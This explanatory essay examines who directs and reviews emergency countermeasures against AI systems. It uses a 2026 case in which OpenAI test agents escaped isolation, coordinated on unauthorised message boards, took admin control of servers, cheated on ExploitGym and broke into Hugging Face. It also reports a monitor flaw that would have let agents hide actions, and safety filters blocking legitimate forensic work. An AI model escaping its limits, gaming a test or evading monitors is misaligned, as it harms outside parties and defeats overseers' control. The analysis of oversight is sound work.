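# Human direction, automation and review in emergency responses to AI threats

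## Who directs an emergency response to an AI, and who checks it

An emergency response to an AI system is what people and software do when the system has begun to cause harm or looks likely to. They have to notice the problem, decide that it is real, and act. A countermeasure is any action that stops, contains or disables the system, and its operator is the person, team or program that chooses and carries it out. The subject draws on computer security, where companies have long kept staff on call for break-ins, and on military ethics, where philosophers have argued for two decades about weapons that pick their own targets. It has become practical because companies now run AI agents, which are programs that use a language model and ordinary software tools to work through long tasks, often for hours and with nobody watching each step.

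Suppose a monitoring tool at a company that tests AI agents reports, at three in the morning, that something inside the network is probing one machine after another for open connections. The only engineer on call traces the probing to an agent in the middle of a test. She can let the test continue, since the probing may be part of it, or she can pause it. She can also cut off the shared server the agent is using, which would stop a few hundred colleagues' computing jobs too. She has only ten minutes of evidence, and her manager is asleep. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, received a roughly similar alert on 27 June 2026, and its on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required.

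It is unclear how much of the response the engineer should direct herself rather than leave to software, and whether anyone else could catch her mistake.

### Six tasks in one response

Stopping an AI system involves six tasks: detecting that something is wrong, judging what it is and how serious it is, choosing a countermeasure, authorising it, carrying it out, and undoing it once the danger has passed. Software can take over any of these tasks. Engineers describe the degree of automation by the human's position relative to "the loop", the cycle of sensing and acting. With a human in the loop, the action happens only if a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the action happens automatically, but a person watching can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the action happens automatically and no person can intervene in time.

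| Task | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A person reads the logs and raises the alarm | Software raises the alarm, and a person can cancel it | The alarm sets off the next step before anyone reads it |
| Judge | A person decides whether the danger is real | Software rates the danger, and a person can overrule the rating | The rating takes effect within milliseconds |
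| Choose | A person picks the countermeasure | Software picks one, and a person can swap it for another | A fixed rule ties each kind of alarm to one countermeasure |
| Authorise | Nothing happens until a named person agrees | The go-ahead takes effect unless a person objects in time | A standing policy gives the go-ahead in every case |
| Carry out | A person types the command | Software shuts machines down one by one, and a person can halt it | Software shuts them all down at once |
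| Undo | A person approves the restart | The system restarts after a delay, and a person can hold it back | The system restarts by itself at once |

Most real arrangements mix the columns, so the phrase "human in the loop" is not very informative unless it specifies the human's task. The engineer in the example authorises the next step, but a tool detected the problem. If the tool also rates the danger and proposes the remedy, her approval rests almost wholly on its output. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007), a paper on autonomous weapons, describes a pilot in the same position. A computer turns radar data into icons that mark each object as friend or foe, and the pilot makes the final decision to fire based on those icons. Sparrow asks whether one can still hold the pilot responsible if the icons are wrong.

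Judging is the least settled of the six tasks. The worst case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND. They want developers to write and rehearse escalation protocols. Without these protocols, the person on call has to set the threshold during the incident.

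Whether an action can be undone largely determines how much harm a mistake does, but planners can easily overlook it. An engineer who pauses a test can resume it the next morning, but if she deletes it, she can't resume it and may also lose the evidence of what the agent was doing. After its summer incident, OpenAI promised to clarify its decision rights, that is, to state in writing who may make each decision in a response. Its list of decisions starts with pausing or terminating the activity, continues with isolating systems and notifying affected parties, and ends with approving restoration.

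### Directing a response and reviewing it

Human direction and review are separate facts about an emergency response, though people often treat them as the same assurance. If an engineer cuts off a shared server on her own judgement, a human has directed every step that mattered, but nobody has reviewed any of them. Suppose instead that a team spends a month arguing over an automatic cut-off, tests it against old incidents and has a second team try to break it. No human directs the cut-off when it trips, but several people have already examined it, and any of them could have refused to let it go live.

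A plan is unreviewed, in the sense used here, if nobody but its operator has both the information to judge it and the power to halt it while it is being carried out. A manager who is notified of each step but can't stop the next one is not reviewing the plan. Nor is a colleague who has access to the off switch but can't see what the engineer is doing, and who will probably never press it, or will press it at random. A script that one engineer wrote and installed without showing it to anyone is also unreviewed every time it runs, just as her actions by hand would be.

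Timing changes what a reviewer can do. Before a countermeasure begins, a reviewer has hours or weeks and can reject the plan outright, but can judge only the situations that somebody thought to describe. A reviewer who steps in while it is under way can see the actual situation, but the review causes delay and is useful only if the countermeasure is slow enough to stop halfway. Afterward, a reviewer can no longer stop it but can still order a restart, compensate outsiders and change the rule for next time. These remedies are valuable if the countermeasure was a pause, but much less so if it destroyed something.

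When a stop completes in milliseconds, reviewers can prevent an error only by reviewing the stop in advance. Their review covers only the conditions they foresaw. For example, if they approved a cut-off for a server when ten people used it, and a thousand people later depend on that server, the cut-off is effectively unreviewed.

### The case for people and the case for automation

The usual case for having a person direct the response begins with context that no designer can fully list beforehand. The engineer may know, for example, that the security team scheduled a scan for that night, or that a partner hospital relies on the server. A countermeasure may also take something away from people who had no part in the incident. They have reason to want someone with authority to make the decision, and they will want an explanation afterwards. Sparrow, writing about war, holds that the relatives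 of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. A business that lost a day's work has a weaker claim of the same sort.

Automation's first advantage is speed. Sparrow, who opposes autonomous weapons, expected that air combat would often leave too little time for a human to make a decision. Time can also be short when containing an AI. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system has gained significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), a paper on machines that learn, identifies two situations in which no person can supervise a running machine. In one, the machine has better information than its operator, as a radar-based flight control system does. In the other, the machine works too fast and handles too many variables for a human to control it in real time, as do the controller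 for sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower and the computer that runs a nuclear power plant.

Software also does not get tired at night or delay a costly shutdown for fear of looking foolish. A person might reasonably delay, because a false alarm has visible consequences, while failing to act on a warning may have none.

Some writers add that choosing a human process over an AI can also harm people. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that a commander accepts foreseeable and avoidable harm, for the sake of feeling safe from blame, by knowingly picking a slower or less discriminating human process when a more precise and tightly constrained AI option is available. The argument depends on the AI option being more precise, which is hard to know beforehand in a new kind of emergency.

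### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) described a difficulty with holding someone responsible for the result. He argued that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely, and have suitable alternatives. These conditions give clear answers for ordinary machines. The operating manual describes what the device will do, and an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the consequences. A candle's owner is responsible if it burns down the house, but its maker is responsible if it explodes.

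Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine learns while it works. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses what it has learned to steer. If it falls into a hole, the operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer wrote a sound algorithm correctly. The rover acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Cases like this make up the responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm because nobody had enough knowledge or control. Matthias thought that society must either give up such machines, which he did not consider realistic, or face the gap.

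Sparrow considers a harder case, in which an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, for reasons of its own and without any malfunction. He argues that its programmers are not to blame unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer of this limitation, and a system that learns will make choices they could neither predict nor control. Commanders are responsible for artillery shells that miss, but the more the aircraft selects its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its decisions. Sparrow also rejects holding the machine responsible, because punishment requires something that can suffer. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical because it wrongs either the people they kill, if nobody is held responsible for their deaths, or the officer who is blamed by default.

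How much of this applies to countermeasures depends on the kind of automation. On Matthias's reasoning, a cut-off that trips at a fixed level of network traffic creates no responsibility gap, because it does what its specification describes and the people who set the level answer for it. The gap appears when a learning system judges or chooses, for instance when one AI model monitors another and decides which of its activities to shut down. Sparrow's conclusion applies less well, because it rests on what combatants owe to those they kill, and most countermeasures cause people to lose working time and data. His worry about the officer still applies, since people can easily blame an automated failure on whoever was closest to it.

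Putting a person in charge does not remove the accountability gap either. The engineer with ten minutes of evidence may make an honest mistake that nobody could fairly blame her for. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has argued that accountability gaps for autonomous weapons matter only if they are larger than those that already exist for human soldiers. A reply to him, *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), accepts that the human gap is real but argues that it is not inevitable, and doubts that anyone can cleanly compare the gaps for soldiers and for autonomous weapons.

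Another answer is to assign responsibility before anything happens. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) proposes "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machines do, including what nobody expected. A company could already do this by naming an executive. Injured parties would then have someone to hold responsible, and the executive would have a strong motive to ask difficult questions before agreeing. But the arrangement would not give the executive the knowledge or control that Matthias thought fair blame requires, so punishing them might still be unjust. A milder version, in which the person accepts a duty to explain and justify what happened but not liability to punishment, seems easier to defend.

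Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2025), argues that there is an abundance of responsibility for AI harms rather than a gap. This has some plausibility in emergency responses. The person who set the threshold, the manager who put only one engineer on the night shift and the executive who approved the test all contributed to the outcome. But if each can blame the others, the business that lost a day's work may find it as hard to get an answer as if nobody were responsible.

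### Meaningful human control

In the debate on autonomous weapons, governments and campaigners settled on the demand that such systems stay under "meaningful human control", but agreed little on what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define the term in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on has neither the information nor the options to control anything. They instead set two necessary conditions.

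They call the first tracking. The system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons, and it must keep doing so when the circumstances change. Their example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would label a husky in the snow as a wolf. An automatic stop can have the same defect. If it trips on heavy network traffic, it tracks people's reason for installing it only as long as heavy traffic and danger go together. It will miss an agent that does damage without generating much traffic, and a large, harmless backup will set it off.

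The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. The organisation has both kinds of understanding, but no one person does, so there is a responsibility gap. A monitoring vendor and an on-call engineer could divide their knowledge in the same way.

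Neither condition requires the responsible person to be close to the act in time or space, so the account leaves room for automation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use aircraft collision avoidance as an example. When two aircraft come dangerously close, pilots defer to the automatic system by default because the decision must be made in a split second. They can override it, and airlines have policies for when that is justified. Before take-off, pilots also have a duty to check, or have others check, that the system will let them do what they ought to do in the air. Designers must not make that check impossible or unduly difficult. If a pilot skips the check and the system later prevents them from avoiding a collision, the responsibility traces back to the skipped check.

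Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can meet both conditions and still be used wrongly. They give the case of a commander who, to gain an advantage, knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon is under meaningful human control, and the commander is culpable. An engineer likewise has meaningful human control over a shutdown script if she wrote it, knows exactly what it will do and is ready to take the blame. She may still be wrong about whether the agent is dangerous or who else is using the server, and neither condition requires a second person who could see the plan and stop it.

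## OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

Between May and July 2026, staff at OpenAI faced the on-call engineer's choice several times. The company was training and testing new models. Without any person telling them to, agents built on these models escaped their isolated environment, communicated with each other without permission, and eventually broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of models' ability to exploit software weaknesses, and OpenAI concluded that they were trying to cheat on it.

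On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about decisions by OpenAI's staff comes from these two documents. They rarely give reasons for the decisions, and they identify people only by role, such as "an internal team", so a reader usually can't tell how many people took part.

### Late May: an internal team notices

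By 26 May, agents in training runs were leaving each other messages on a shared internal server that OpenAI had provided only for installing software packages. Some had also reached the internet against the rules of their environment. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent do both. OpenAI does not identify the team, describe what it did next or mention any decision to stop a run. It is unclear whether anyone on the team had the authority to end a training run or told someone who did, and there is no record of a review.

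Failing to act at this stage probably did more harm than it seemed to. The models were being trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The research model that later drove the break-in was trained during the weeks when its agents could reach the message board and the internet. OpenAI later reviewed the logs of one training run and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as the run went on. A pause in May might therefore have changed what the model learned, whereas repairing the server later could not.

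### 27 June: the advice to let the run continue

On 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert after detecting something scanning the research network for open connections. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run was not required.

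The word "advised" suggests that someone else made the final decision, perhaps the researchers running the test. OpenAI does not say who, and the record contains neither the staff's reasons nor any sign of a second opinion. The staff's reasons may have been sound, because agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, and the test can appear to be going well when an agent probes its surroundings.

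But the on-call staff underestimated the problem because they did not know that agents had gained administrator control of the package server the day before. Staff found evidence of this only on 5 July. The on-call staff could also have stopped the run at little risk.

A stop on 27 June might have led someone to examine the server more closely, eight days before an outage forced them to. It would not necessarily have prevented the break-in, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to runs that began ten days after 27 June.

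### 4 to 7 July: the outage and the restart

The agents kept the server so busy that it failed late on 4 July. A monitoring system raised an alert the next day, and responders investigated and found that someone or something had taken over the server with administrator rights. They opened a security incident, took the server offline, preserved its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI later told METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, that it had also paused a number of evaluations.

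Their repair addressed a software flaw. They closed the route by which the agents had taken control, rebuilt the server and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The rebuild also wiped the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time that the board existed, or what the communication between agents meant. On 6 July the rebuilt server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses, which would have suggested to anyone who checked that the repair was working.

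The only decision before the break-in with a recorded approval is the restart of experiments on 7 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI approved the restart that day, and that researchers then launched ExploitGym runs with at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. Neither METR nor OpenAI names the person who approved the restart or describes the evidence they saw. The first runs in METR's data began at around 21:00 UTC. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were back on the internet about three hours later, at 00:06.

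Whether this approval amounted to a review depends on what the approver knew. Anyone who looked at the rebuilt server would have seen that the known flaw was gone. But the approver also needed to know that agents had been cooperating for weeks to get around the server's limits, because agents that had done so once were likely to look for another way. If the approver was among the leaders who had not heard of the message board, they could not have weighed that risk.

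### 11 to 13 July: the intrusion

From 11 to 13 July, agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and copied private data. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running their first command on one machine to having administrator access across several of Hugging Face's clusters in under 13 hours.

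The record does not suggest that anyone at OpenAI knew. Whoever was running the tests could presumably have ended them at any point, but nothing prompted them to. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and flag signs of trouble. They covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

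OpenAI had switched off other safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. That reason doesn't explain the lack of a monitor that only reads and reports, since such a monitor wouldn't affect the score. More likely, the company had concentrated its monitoring on coding work and had not yet extended it to its research tests. Neither document shows whether anyone approved that gap.

Much of the attack stopped at around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents on the message board, including the most important coordinators, ceased running at the same moment. Nobody has explained why. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, because the agents had not been discussing any approaching limit, but its investigators could not identify the process. If METR is right, OpenAI's systems interrupted an attack that OpenAI's staff did not know about. Hugging Face shut out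 the remaining agents on 13 July.

In the logs that OpenAI published, some agents judged the attack unethical and left, and others took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. The agents had developed rules for asking each other to hold, veto or proceed. One agent held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that this was unauthorised, then proceeded when another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The second agent had no more authority over Hugging Face's servers than the first, so the rules coordinated the attack without providing an independent check on it.

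### 19 to 29 July: the alert, the link and the shutdowns

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attackers had reached any of OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned back to the company's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

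That day the monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the package server's credentials. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and began to stop the active runs before they had any reason to connect the alert with Hugging Face. On 27 June, staff had advised the opposite after an alert from a monitoring tool about the same test. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but the July responders were looking at a much deeper compromise, and the outage two weeks earlier may have made them warier.

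OpenAI's responders made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response and had come across the name of OpenAI's server in its investigation. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and at first cut off outbound network access for every job in the affected research environment. The network cutoff interrupted colleagues who had nothing to do with the incident, a disruption that the earlier decision to let the run continue had avoided. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

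Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July staff reported that they had stopped all work involving the research model's family and locked away the weights, the numerical values that make up a model. On 25 July they ended all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. On 29 July they shut down one more version from the same family, which the first sweep had missed and which was still receiving a little traffic. Stopping every copy of a model requires a complete list of the copies, which OpenAI apparently did not have.

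There is more evidence of review in this period. Teams worked with help from the security company CrowdStrike and reported regularly to executives, who could presumably have halted any step. OpenAI also says that its internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board reviewed the repair work and the investigation. It gives no example of a reviewer rejecting or changing a countermeasure, so it is hard to know how thorough these reviews were.

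### Whether hindsight explains the delay

In its technical report, OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary it published the same day, OpenAI also refers to hindsight but says that the signals "should have" triggered one. OpenAI concedes much more in the summary, because "should have" implies that somebody fell short.

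People can fairly object that a criticism relies on hindsight if they lacked the facts at the time, or had them but could not reasonably have understood their significance. OpenAI had the facts, since one team had seen the messages and the internet access in May, and the responders of 27 June had connected the scanning with the message board.

The defence is stronger on what the facts meant. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorisation, and a member of staff who found odd notes on a package server in May could hardly have predicted it. But many of these runs were not allowed to use the internet, and staff could recognise that an agent which reached it had broken its isolation without foreseeing an attack on another company.

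The statement that the significance of the early signals was not apparent to the leaders responsible may well be true, because the people who saw the signals may not have been the people who led the July response. If so, the problem was mainly how information passed between them, rather than that the signals' significance became clear only in hindsight. OpenAI partly accepts this, acknowledging weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings.

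The company has not said why the information went no further. The May team may have had no rule requiring them to report what they saw. They may also have reported it to someone who thought it unimportant, or assumed that others already knew. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. This could mean that researchers widely knew about the behaviour at the time, but they could equally have learned of it from the investigation. Each explanation calls for a different fix, and a rule requiring staff to report would help much less if people had reported the behaviour and been ignored.

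The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also all fell on weekends. OpenAI does not mention staffing as a factor, but on weekends an on-call engineer is least likely to have a colleague available to question a decision.

### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face had to respond to the same agents without knowing what they were or who was running them. It used AI for much of the work. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its detection system uses language models to sort security alerts and separate real signals from everyday noise. The system detected the intrusion by connecting several of these signals.

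Staff then ran AI analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline of the attack, list the stolen credentials and tell real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later reconstruction that covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

Hugging Face first sent the logs for this analysis to leading commercial models, which run on their developers' computers. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the developers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), on the company's own machines. This also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the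 company.

The filters had the same defect as the wolf-and-husky classifier. They reacted to attack code, which usually accompanies a bad purpose but didn't in this case. They also blocked requests automatically, and the people affected had no quick way to appeal. METR's investigators ran into the same kind of block when they used an OpenAI model to study the attack, but they were working in OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI gave them access without the filter. Hugging Face had no such arrangement with the providers it tried. The company advises others to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one, and adds that it is not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

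At Hugging Face, software did most of the detecting and a large part of the judging, using models that staff chose and set to work. Staff also appear to have carried out the containment, which involved closing the weaknesses that had let the agents in, removing the agents from the affected clusters, rebuilding the compromised machines and replacing credentials. Hugging Face does not credit software with choosing or authorising any of these steps, but it also does not say who approved them or whether anyone checked them first. Its response is no better documented than OpenAI's in that respect.

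As one of its repairs, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Presumably some alerts took longer before, which would have limited the value of detecting intrusions with AI. The company gives no figure for any delay during the attack.

It is also uncertain how far Hugging Face could trust the AI analysis, because it reports the time saved but no error rate. METR used AI agents for a similar job and reported that they missed large amounts of data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, described the analysis as "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR used a different model, so its experience doesn't show that Hugging Face's analysis was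 wrong. Errors may also have mattered less for containment, since replacing a few credentials unnecessarily does little harm, although wrongly concluding that a credential is safe could let the attackers back in.

### What the outside reviewers could examine

Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, others in the industry asked for more detail. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack so others could study them (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). In a statement to Fortune, OpenAI promised a thorough review with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026).

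On 29 July OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, worked in OpenAI's offices for six days in total. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data each time, increasing the number of agent transcripts they had from about 285 to about 1,300. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

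Accounts of the period under review differ. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and Redwood's investigator, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), both give it as 7 to 13 July. According to the full report, OpenAI set it at 26 June to 13 July. The difference matters little because virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Both versions exclude the team's observations in May and the alert and shutdowns after 13 July.

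The on-call advice of 27 June falls inside the longer period, but the investigators had no mandate to examine it. Their agreement listed seven questions about the models and the test: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the design of ExploitGym contributed. None covered what OpenAI's staff knew or decided. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs.

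OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The investigators could say whether it had removed something important, and they stated that it had not, apart from the cases they marked. METR acknowledges that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. As a sensible containment measure, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, so the investigators could not run it, which limited what they could test.

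The critics mostly objected to the terms. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI had dictated them. It also quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who complained that a company could run thousands of agents with no oversight or licence. A commenter on the online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States.

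Another complaint, from the blogger Zvi (2026) in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, was that OpenAI's own report showed "a distinct lack of self-reflection", especially about decision making and safety culture. This seems largely right. The report is detailed about the agents, sometimes to the minute, but has only one sentence on the advice of 27 June.

The investigators were grateful for OpenAI's openness and thought the exercise set a strong precedent. The company let them in while its own inquiry was still running and extended their access when they pointed out gaps. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR still wants more from future inquiries into the worst incidents, with outside experts leading or reviewing them, running the models involved and analysing the training data. These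 steps would mainly explain the agents' behaviour. To find out why nobody stopped the run on 27 June, investigators would also need to read the on-call messages and interview the people who wrote them.

Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood carried out a separate pilot review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its staff's response before the break-in.

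## OpenAI's thirty-minute pause rule

While that review continued, OpenAI changed what it expects of staff on call. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gives an early version of the new rule, which makes pausing the default. If a monitor reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the report is false.

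On 27 June the on-call staff had apparently done the opposite, letting the test run unless they saw a reason to stop it. They knew the scanning was real, so they could hardly have shown that the alarm was false. It is uncertain whether the new rule would have covered them, because it applies to the monitors that read a model's reasoning, and the June alert came from an ordinary network security tool.

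### From alert to pause

Detectors first inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of one). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's reasoning, tool use and full sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces in this system. The most severe alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment, according to OpenAI's technical report.

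One of the two 30-minute periods is a target for the monitoring system, and the other is a limit on the people who respond. In its summary of the incident, OpenAI counts the second period from when responders are paged, so a dangerous run could continue for an hour after the monitors detected it without anyone breaking the rule.

Neither clock starts until a monitor flags something. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June. OpenAI found out 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity. Even if the rule had existed in June, it would have made no difference, because no monitor had flagged the case.

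The rule's test is also narrower than it looks, because it concerns only whether the alarm is false. An alarm can be true but unimportant, as when an agent crosses a boundary but does nothing that worries the engineer on call. Read literally, the rule still requires her to pause the run. If she takes "false positive" to mean "nothing to worry about", she is making the same kind of judgement that the staff made on 27 June.

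When an alarm goes off, OpenAI pages three teams, which should put several informed people in a position to stop the run. But its August documents don't specify whether all three teams must agree that an alarm is false or whether one person can clear it. If one person can, the decision to continue may get no more review than it did in June. The technical report lists clarifying decision rights as work still to do.

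The rule applies when a model can use tools during reinforcement learning or testing. It covers models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that took a smaller part in the Hugging Face attack. For Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI was then preparing for release, monitoring covers all work with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between workloads.

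### What was in force and what came later

In August 2026, a person had to carry out the pause, so a test presumably kept running if nobody answered a page. OpenAI was still working on software to terminate a test if a page went unanswered for "a short period of time", and on a tool for finding and halting tests across the whole company. It described "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe issues as an "end goal".

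Press accounts did not always distinguish between a pause by staff and an automatic one. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that the procedures call for staff to pause the run, which matches OpenAI's description. Two weeks later, another Fortune article (2026) described tools that "trigger an automatic pause" if staff cannot resolve the alert in time. The difference matters when nobody answers the alert, because an automatic pause would still stop the run, which the rule in force did not do.

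OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, describes monitors that check the released model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. At least one training run also had an automatic stop, which staff expected to work on 20 September but which failed. OpenAI then improved its shutdown systems before resuming its most advanced training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed both monitoring and blocking safeguards among the company's protections. None of this establishes that a fully autonomous shutdown is in place.

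Fortune reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said it had built a tool similar to OpenAI's. The article describes OpenAI's tool as pausing work automatically, but "similar" leaves it unclear whether a person or a program makes the pause at Anthropic. Both companies blamed part of the problem on their training environments, where a model can learn that cheating earns a reward.

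### When a review is worth the delay

A short calculation helps in choosing between pausing automatically and letting someone review the alarm first. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, C the cost of a needless pause, h the harm per minute while a real threat runs, and t the length of the review in minutes. An automatic pause wastes C whenever the alarm is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. A perfect review never pauses needlessly, but it lets a real threat run for t minutes, so its expected cost is p·h·t. The two are equal when

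t = (1 − p)C / (p·h).

If a review would take longer than this, the automatic pause is cheaper.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of alarms are real, that a needless pause costs $20,000, and that a real threat does $50,000 of harm per minute. An automatic pause then costs an average of $19,600 per alarm, and each minute of review before a pause costs an average of $1,000, so the automatic pause is cheaper only if review would take more than 19.6 minutes. If a needless pause costs $20 million instead, the break-even point rises to 19,600 minutes, or about 13.6 days. OpenAI says that its summer pauses caused great cost and delay, but doesn't give a figure.

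With the same p and h, a 30-minute review is worthwhile only if a needless pause would cost more than about $31,000. Pausing a small test might well cost less than that, and pausing a large training run far more, so it seems hard to justify the same half hour for both. OpenAI's arrangements partly follow this logic. Its monitors automatically stop a customer's task, which usually costs little, but in August it left the decision to pause a training run to people.

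The formula assumes that harm arrives at a steady rate from the moment of the alarm, that the automatic pause ends it instantly, and that reviewers cost nothing and make no mistakes. When the alarm is real, both methods end in a pause, so the losses from that pause cancel out.

It also treats C as a fixed sum, although a pause often costs more the longer it lasts. Suppose software pauses the run immediately and a person reviews the alarm during the pause. If each minute of pause costs c, a false alarm costs c·t, and the expected cost is (1 − p)·c·t. The t then cancels from both sides of the comparison, so pausing first is better whenever p·h is greater than (1 − p)c. With the figures above, that means a minute of pause must cost less than about $1,020. The company can therefore use both automation and review for anything that can stop and restart quickly. The case is weaker for a large training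 run, which may take hours to restart however short the review, because the restart adds a fixed cost.

### Reviewers who err and harm that comes at once

Real reviewers make two kinds of mistake. Let f be the share of false alarms for which they pause anyway, and m the share of real alarms that they dismiss. If each dismissed threat does further harm L before somebody stops it, a review costs p(h·t + m·L) + (1 − p)·f·C, and the break-even time becomes

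t = (1 − f)(1 − p)C / (p·h) − m·L/h.

| Case | Needless pause costs $20,000 | Needless pause costs $20 million |
|---|---|---|
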